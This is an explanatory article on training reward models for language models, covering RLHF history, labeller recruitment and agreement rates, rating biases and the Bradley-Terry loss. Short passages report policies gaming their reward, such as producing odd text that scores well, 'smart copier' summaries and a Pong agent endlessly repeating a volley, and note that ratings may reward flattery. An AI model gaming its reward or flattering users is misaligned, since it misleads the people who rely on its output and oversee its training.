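# Training reward models from human, model-generated and user ratings

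## What is a reward model, and why train one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how highly someone would rate the answer, usually as a single number. Developers of language models use this number as the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the ratings used to train the reward model come from people, and usually reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model supplies some or all of them.

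In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two models' responses to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

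The prompt is the text a user types, and the answer is the text the language model returns (many papers write "response" or "completion"). The model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples from them, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers who view the model this way call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Developers have two main ways of changing a policy after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good answers and train the policy to imitate them. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The policy tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever was rewarded more. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that turns a heater on or off and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Because somebody could write that reward in one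 line, the thermostat can learn by trial and error, switching at random at first and, after many rounds, heating the room when it is cold.

### Why nobody writes the reward as a formula

Most of what people want from a machine can't be written as a short formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the person who wrote the approximation.

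Text has the same problem. Researchers on summarisation long relied on ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by the wording it shares with a reference summary written by a person. A summary that shares many words with the reference can still get the main fact wrong, and an excellent one can score poorly because its wording differs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred summaries from models trained against a reward model to summaries from models trained against ROUGE.

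Training a model to imitate examples avoids the need for a formula, but it has limits. Stiennon and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to copy every example, including the bad ones. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there may be no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add, in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

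Much of the case for reward models rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated this assumption explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They noted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as finding it, although they argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. The assumption is plausible for a wedding toast or a summary of a short post, but much less secure for a long proof or a large program, where a rater may miss an important error.

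### The loop, with one prompt

Suppose a user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." Lambert offers two possible answers. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other says that panic is a normal reaction, then suggests practising once and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember.

The loop begins when the policy, which has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, answers the prompt several times. A rater reads two of the answers and marks the second as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make a preference pair, and the developer gathers many thousands of these across many prompts.

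The developer then trains the reward model, which usually starts as a copy of the language model with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a score. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model is a formula that connects the scores to the labels by converting the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred. The label doesn't record why the second answer won. The reason might be its warmth, its concrete advice or just its length, and the reward model needs a good variety of other pairs to distinguish between these.

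Next, in reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and each update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. No person reads the answers during this process. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score to keep the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from their starting point.

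After enough training, the policy writes answers unlike the ones the raters saw, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. So the developer samples answers from the new policy, collects fresh ratings and refits the reward model. Ratings of answers from the current policy or a close predecessor are called on-policy data. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

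How much fresh ratings help depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared collecting ratings throughout training with collecting them all beforehand. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh ratings 71% of the time. On a simpler task, continuing a passage in a given style, the paper found no real difference.

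Developers train a reward model because the policy writes too many answers during training for human raters to score them all directly. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy wrote two million answers, while the summarisation models needed about 60,000 human judgements. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward cut human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. Leike and colleagues saw another advantage in separating the reward model, which learns what to achieve, from the policy, which learns how to achieve it. Developers can then examine the objective separately from the behaviour, or attach a more capable policy to the same reward model.

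### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Learning a reward from people's judgements predates large language models. Lambert traces the idea to systems such as TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions one after another and the agent learned from a model of those scores. Christiano and colleagues brought it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which there was no true reward, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

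Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to text in 2019, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained it with 5,000 human comparisons to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to those of the original model 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source and skipping the preamble. Labellers preferred these copied summaries to ones that people had written, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model had fitted the labellers' judgements well enough, but the problem was that those judgements favoured copying.

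In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelling. They sent comparisons out in large batches, retrained between batches, and stayed in regular contact with the labellers. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by supervised fine-tuning. Part of the improvement came from the trained models learning to write longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

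In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) widened the task from summaries to nearly anything a customer might ask. Their prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's models, and about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

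Those two figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and the reward model. Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only the supervised stage gives a better indication of the reward model's own effect. InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said the training matched the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. OpenAI announced later in 2022 that ChatGPT used the same methods, with small changes in data collection, and RLHF became standard practice.

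### Where rewards come from now

Ratings today come from three sources. The first is paid labellers, who compare or score answers under written instructions, as they did for InstructGPT. The second is language models, which can do the same job far more cheaply. Lambert writes that they became reliable judges with the GPT-4 generation, and that academic studies find their preference labels about as useful as human ones, while leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The third is the users of a deployed product. They may press a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers, and what they do or write next can serve as implicit feedback, meaning evidence of satisfaction that they weren't asked to give.

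A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, so it needs no ratings. If the prompt is a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the final answer with it. If the prompt asks for code, a program can run the code against unit tests, which are small automatic checks that it behaves as required. A check can be incomplete, as when faulty code passes a thin set of tests, but it does not depend on a network's predictions about answers outside its training data. Some prompts cannot be checked this way, however, and no unit test can determine whether the panicking presenter received a good answer.

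Post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, therefore now mixes the two kinds of reward. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used verifiable rewards for its main run and finished with a stage that combined them with reward models for general preferences. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such specialists and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine. Training specialists separately allows developers to use a different reward in each domain.

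Rubrics fall between learned and verifiable rewards. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge, usually a language model, uses to mark an answer. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest artefacts for a museum exhibition. It requires exactly five artefacts and language that stimulates curiosity. A simple program could almost check the first criterion but could not check the second.

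### Three jobs for a language model that judges

Writers often use "AI feedback", "generative reward model" and "LLM-as-a-judge" interchangeably, but the terms can refer to three different arrangements. The presentation prompt shows how they differ.

A language model may supply the training labels instead of a human labeller. For example, it reads a blunt answer and a warm one, picks the warm one, and its choice is added to a dataset. The developer then trains a separate reward model on that dataset. The labelling model's role ends once it has produced the labels, so it never scores the policy's answers.

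A generative reward model scores the policy's answers during reinforcement learning, as an ordinary reward model does, but it gives its judgment as text, often after writing out some reasoning. For example, it might write that the warm answer gives the user something to do tonight, then pick that answer as the better of the two. Developers train it specifically for judging, on preference pairs or on problems with known answers.

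An untrained judge is a general-purpose language model that is prompted to judge answers but has no special training for it. A developer may instruct it to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, and end with a letter naming the winner. If the developer turns its verdicts directly into rewards, they don't need to train a separate reward model.

A labelling model usually costs less to run than an untrained judge inside the training loop. It labels each pair once, perhaps tens of thousands of pairs in all, whereas the judge has to score every answer the policy produces, which can run to millions. A developer who finds that the labelling model favours long answers can also correct or discard the labels before fitting the reward model. If an untrained judge has the same bias, it directly affects the reward, and the developer has to rewrite the instructions or change the judge.

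## How are ratings collected from paid labellers, and how reliable are they?

A developer who wants human preference pairs can hire labellers directly or pay a data vendor, such as Scale AI, to recruit and manage them. The developer gives the vendor prompts, answers and written instructions, gets labels back in batches, and decides which to keep. Each of these choices affects what the reward model learns to score highly.

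### From contract to delivered labels

According to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, a smaller contract typically costs about $500,000 and delivers labels over six weeks. Vendors can organise only a limited number of good labellers, so they favour large or well-known customers, and a buyer who needs labels for mathematics or coding has to reserve them weeks ahead. Lambert reports that some data companies delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

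Prompts can come from users, labellers or public collections. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers to invent prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the older GPT-3 models. Once an early InstructGPT was available, they relied mostly on prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page, where OpenAI warned them that it might train on what they typed. They took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and removed personal details from the training set. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset whose prompts were sampled from two open collections of chatbot conversations, across a range of topics, languages and levels of complexity.

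Next the developer samples answers, ideally from a recent checkpoint (a saved version of the model in training), so that the labels are on-policy. Lambert concedes that public evidence for the importance of on-policy labels is thin, but several well-known projects have collected labels this way. Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that, roughly once a week for about five weeks, replaced the models labellers talked to. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues paired answers from 17 models, because the dataset was not meant for one particular model. Its labels are therefore off-policy for any new model trained on it.

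The labeller then sees the prompt and the answers on a screen. In Anthropic's version, the labeller chatted with the model, chose between two possible replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from the chosen reply. When the aim was to collect examples of harm, labellers picked the more harmful reply, so those conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let labellers pick the better reply instead. On OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT, labellers scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers. According to Lambert, researchers have done little to study the effects of such design details. One open question is whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers,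 since that may reward flattery.

Labellers use written guidelines to decide which answer is better when two fail in different ways. HelpSteer3's labellers had to weigh overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, and an answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city ranks above one with the right date and city but the wrong winner. Labellers could search the web but not use a chatbot. They had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset doesn't directly show how to answer them.

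Guidelines can also change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs as they learned what confused people. While collecting training labels, they told labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they really cared about those. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to judge the finished model. OpenAI published the final labelling instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, which links to a recovered copy.

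Labels arrive weekly, and the early batches are mostly for calibration. The developer reads them, finds out where labellers have misunderstood the task, and clarifies the instructions. Developers discard more labels from these batches than from later ones. Ziegler and colleagues showed Scale AI what they wanted by providing about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. In the six-week contract Lambert describes, the team hopes to see new labels improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without working training and testing software may not see this improvement in time and still have to accept labels on answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a final model.

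Outsiders can rarely check how ratings were collected or how reliable they are. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the method used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences connected with a model. Standard contract terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data they paid for.

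### What labellers record and what training keeps

A labelling screen can collect much more information than a reward model normally uses. Most developers reduce the ratings to a binary label, marking one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

| Format | What the labeller records | What the binary label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which answer is better | Nothing, but the labeller never said how much better or why |
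| Graded preference on 5 or 8 points | Which answer is better and by how much; the 5-point version allows a tie | The strength of the preference, and any tie |
| Ranking of several answers | An order from best to worst | Ties, and the position of each pair within the whole order |
| Separate ratings from 1 to 5 | How good each answer is on its own | The level of quality, so two excellent answers look like two poor ones |
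| Written comments | Reasons, in the labeller's words | All of it |

Reducing labellers' ratings to which reply they preferred discards much of their judgement. Bai and colleagues let labellers express how strongly they preferred a reply, but dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Among the comparisons they kept, a slight preference for one pleasant reply over another counted as much as a preference over a reply full of invented facts. Labellers for InstructGPT could mark replies as tied, and their on-screen instructions encouraged this when quality was similar, but Ouyang and colleagues left ties out of the reward model's training.

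Averaging labels can produce ties even when the rating scale has no middle option. HelpSteer3 uses six grades, from answer A being "much better" to answer B being "much better". Wang and colleagues average three labels for each pair and round the result. If two labellers slightly prefer answer A (−1 each) and a third slightly prefers answer B (+1), the average is −1/3, which rounds to 0. They keep such pairs in the public dataset but exclude them from the reward model's training data.

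Ranking several answers produces many pairs for little extra reading. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples too closely and predicted new ones worse. Keeping each prompt's pairs together during training fixed the problem.

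Lambert points out that the answer chosen in a comparison may be wrong, just less wrong than the other. Separate ratings preserve this information, and developers can still turn them into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Even when labellers score answers separately, it may help to show the answers together. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, warns that people who see a single text may rate it too highly because they don't think of better alternatives. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed labellers two answers at a time but asked for a separate score for each, following earlier research that had found the best agreement with a similar arrangement.

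Labellers' written comments give a rough idea of why they preferred one response to another. HelpSteer3's labellers had to justify each preference in a sentence or two, and Wang and colleagues searched those justifications for common keywords. About 49% contained words related to correctness, about 50% contained words related to clarity and structure, and 31% mentioned length or detail. For science and mathematics prompts, the correctness figure was 62%. The keyword search misses reasons that labellers phrased unusually, and people don't always know why they preferred something.

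Asking labellers more than one question also keeps more information. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared a single overall preference with separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Labellers agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall question, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Agreement on the overall question was probably lower partly because labellers weighed the two qualities differently.

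### Three projects in numbers

| | Ouyang and colleagues: InstructGPT | Bai and colleagues: Anthropic's assistant | Wang and colleagues: HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | About 40 | A small core; early on, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data | More than 6,400 |
| Data | 33,000 prompts with 4 to 9 answers each | About 162,000 comparisons | 40,476 comparisons |
| Labels per comparison | Usually 1 | 1, from the person in the conversation | 3 to 5 |
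| Agreement | 73% among labellers | 63% between labellers and researchers | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

The projects controlled quality in very different ways. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues tested how often each candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75% on both. They also had candidates write answers to delicate prompts and asked them which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. They kept the team of labellers small so that researchers could answer questions in a shared chat room.

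Anthropic checked its labels much less. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well, so they spot-checked the labellers' writing. They let labellers decide largely by intuition what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for noise. About 118,000 of the comparisons concerned helpfulness and 44,000 concerned harm. The researchers later found that they agreed with the labellers 63% of the time, which they called poor.

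Labels like these are hard to predict. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on Anthropic's data to tell chosen replies from rejected ones. None reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Adding measurements of each reply, such as its length, toxicity and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84, so noise in the labels can't be the only reason for the low starting scores.

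For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues put more effort into filtering the labels after collecting them. They dropped a comparison if any labeller had called both answers invalid. Each remaining comparison had three to five labels, and they kept the three that agreed most closely. If those three still differed by more than two points, they dropped the comparison as too subjective or too easy to misjudge. The resulting data is cleaner but under-represents questions on which reasonable people differ.

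The choice of vendor may also affect the ratings. Scale AI's labellers often rated one answer as clearly better, while labellers from Translated, the vendor for the multilingual part, gave ratings that clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its labellers to be decisive, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

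### What an agreement rate shows

Agreement rates need to be compared with the rate expected by chance. Two people picking at random agree 50% of the time when choosing between two answers and 25% of the time when choosing among four. In the four-way comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues used, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on positive story continuations and 46% on summaries. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They had already removed outlying labels, so the 0.89 measures agreement in the filtered data and is a poor guide to how often two new labellers would agree.

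A short calculation shows what a figure like InstructGPT's 73% might imply. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives *p* ≈ 0.84. On these assumptions, about one label in six is wrong, which is quite good for a task this vague. But the calculation would be the same if "right" meant "whatever labellers tend to favour". If every labeller always picked the longer answer, they would agree 100% of the time, whether or not the longer answers were better.

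Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time on average. Their agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. So some disagreement arises because one reader notices details that another misses. Discussion can also produce agreement for worse reasons, such as deference to a confident colleague.

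*Bridging the Gap* stresses that labellers can all agree and still be wrong. They are especially likely to misjudge facts, because checking facts takes time. Bai and colleagues told their labellers that lying isn't helpful, yet the labellers often preferred replies containing web links that a single click would have shown to be broken. A near-even split can mislead too. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes a pair of answers that are close in quality from a pair with a large difference that is hard to notice. Either can split the vote, and the labels alone don't show which kind of pair it was.

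Ziegler and colleagues call it perilous to judge a finished model with the same people who supplied its training labels, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those people, including their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data and had taken no screening test. Members of this group agreed with one another 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. In a related experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned shared preferences, at least among people recruited through the same vendors.

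### Biases towards style

The clearest experimental evidence of labeller bias concerns confident tone. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

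The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). That correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since a confident tone may be justified in good answers. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers were not neutral, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

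Hosking and colleagues also tested which errors lower an overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misreadings of the source mattered much less. In another test, they showed labellers answers that belonged to different prompts. Labellers correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the prompt. People seem to form an overall impression quickly and let it influence their more specific judgements. A reward model trained on overall preferences may therefore learn to avoid refusals much more reliably than falsehoods.

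The evidence on length is more mixed. The labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study tended to favour longer summaries, which accounted for part of the improvement the study measured. Some of that preference was reasonable, because a longer summary can contain more of what the reader needs. In Anthropic's data, Oprea and Bâra found that length and other surface features had only weak effects individually and mattered more in combination.

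Formatting is harder to separate from quality, because guidelines sometimes ask labellers to reward it. HelpSteer3's labellers were told to prefer answers that used lists, tables or paragraphs to improve readability. If a reward model trained on those labels favours tables, that preference may be an overgeneralisation of this instruction. Lambert also describes a "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer influences the preference too much. The study he cites examined reward models, so it is weaker evidence about human labellers.

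The order of the answers seems to matter less, at least in carefully run projects. HelpSteer3 labels averaged −0.003 on the scale from −3 to 3, so labellers showed almost no overall preference for the first or second answer.

To limit the effect of length on ratings, HelpSteer3's labellers were told to lean towards the shorter of two tied answers, and to rate wordiness separately so that it would not affect the overall score. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length when they evaluated their summaries. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated labellers, or collecting several labels per answer and aggregating them carefully, but they tested neither remedy. Several labels would reduce errors from individual carelessness but would do little about a liking for confident prose that most of the labellers share. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to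 detect and correct during training than sycophancy, which reflects habits that few people would think to mention in a guideline.

### Who the labellers are and how they are paid

The early projects recruited labellers from general online labour markets. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. Anthropic invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, after trials with a broader, international pool produced noticeably worse data. It also hired people through Upwork, a freelancing site. Among the 28 selected workers in Anthropic's demographic survey, 68% were white and 71% had at least a college degree.

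As models improved, a general crowd could no longer judge many of the answers. Someone who can't program may prefer the tidier of two programs but can't easily tell which one will fail. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the multilingual part. These requirements also changed where the labellers lived. Americans made up 57% of the general pool but 25% of the coding pool, where 20% of labellers were in India and 15% in Egypt. As evidence that specialists remain valuable, Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them in 2025, even though these companies had the strongest models available to do the labelling. This suggests the companies believed specialists were useful, but it doesn't directly test specialists against models.

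Most of the published information about pay on these projects comes from the companies that bought or sold the work. Payment per task rewards speed, which can affect quality. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where they could pay hourly, but their Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. When the Mechanical Turk workers complained that a slower model was reducing their earnings, Anthropic raised the pay for working with that model.

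In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and the other two were neutral. The respondents were volunteers from a team of about 40 and were answering their own client, so the result may not hold for the rest of the team or the industry. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report the vendors' descriptions of pay and working conditions but give no amounts. Scale AI says its rates reflect skill, project and local living costs, and that workers can report concerns anonymously. Translated says active labellers earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad reviews and disciplinary decisions.

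## How do comparisons between answers become a score?

Preference pairs record which answer won each comparison, but reinforcement learning needs a number for an answer that no rater has seen. Developers therefore assume that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two answers' scores determines the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. They then search for the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

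### The network

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its output layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). In a reward model, the new final layer turns the same list into a score. In Lambert's code in *Lecture 2*, the network processes the prompt and answer together, then multiplies each entry in the list at the answer's last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. By the last token the network has processed the whole answer, so the list can reflect all of it. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, the list has 4,096 entries in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3.

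Training changes the new layer's weights and normally the rest of the network too. Developers typically go through the preference data only once, because repeated passes make the network overfit.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The formula that links scores to labels comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each item a positive strength *p*. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then A's share of their combined strength, *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)), so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A network can output negative numbers, so developers let its score *r* stand for the logarithm of the strength. Replacing *p* with exp(*r*) and dividing top and bottom by exp(*r*(A)) gives

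P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. Lambert calls the result a useful approximation of human preferences.

The same formula follows from a simple model of rater error, described in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Each rater adds a random error to each answer's true score and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices obey the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This derivation assumes that all raters share one true score for each answer and disagree only because of the errors.

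Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to minimise. Each preference pair then contributes

loss = −ln σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

In the panicking presenter example, suppose the reward model currently scores the warm answer 1 and the blunt answer 0. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the warm answer is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the rater prefers the warm answer, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the rater prefers the blunt one.

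| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column shows the steepness of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted probability. The loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down by this amount, so an unexpected label has a much stronger effect than an expected one. Training changes these scores by adjusting parameters that the network also uses to score every other answer. One label about a nervous presenter therefore shifts the scores of many similar answers, which is how the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

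When raters disagree about a pair, the pushes from their labels balance at a particular gap between the two scores. Suppose 73 out of 100 labels favour the warm answer. At a gap of 1, each of those 73 labels widens the gap with a push of 0.27 and each of the other 27 narrows it with a push of 0.73, so the totals cancel. If the network can score the two answers independently, the fitted gap is ln(share / (1 − share)), where "share" is the fraction of labels that favour the first answer. If every label agrees, no finite gap balances the pushes, and the two scores keep moving apart for as long as training continues.

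### Why only differences count

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to the presenter wouldn't change any predicted probability or loss. A wedding toast that scores 4 therefore isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 2, and a score of 0 doesn't indicate any particular quality. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, comparisons can determine only differences. Anyone who wants absolute values has to set them by convention, for instance by making the average score for each prompt zero.

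The position of the scores has no fixed meaning, but in principle this does no harm in reinforcement learning, where the policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. The size of the gap between two scores does have a fixed meaning, so doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% chance that one answer is preferred into 88%.

### Ties, degrees of preference and rankings

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. One repair is to count a tie as half a win for each answer. Another dates from 1967, when Rao and Kupper added a number θ, at least 1, that makes winning harder:

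P(A wins) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + θ exp(*r*(B))).

The probability left over after the two win probabilities is the probability of a tie. With θ = 5 and equal scores, each answer wins one sixth of comparisons and the other two thirds are ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares this model with Davidson's 1970 model, which also allows ties but keeps the ratio between the two win probabilities the same as in Bradley and Terry's formula.

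In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) worked out what happens when a labelling screen forces raters to choose between tied answers. They assume that raters then pick at random. These random choices add equally to both sides and narrow the gap between the fitted scores, so that with θ = 5 a true gap of 1 comes out as about 0.58. The answers keep their order, but the scores understate the strength of the preference. To test a correction, they trained a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The answers were judged by two language models and no people, and the corrected policy had a small advantage, winning 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a winner.

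Developers have also tried to use the strength of a preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap before applying the sigmoid. The margin was as much as 3 for a "significantly better" answer and 0 for a "negligibly better" one, so a strong preference required a wider gap. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. A third method treats a strong preference as, say, a 95% vote for the winner and a weak one as a 65% vote.

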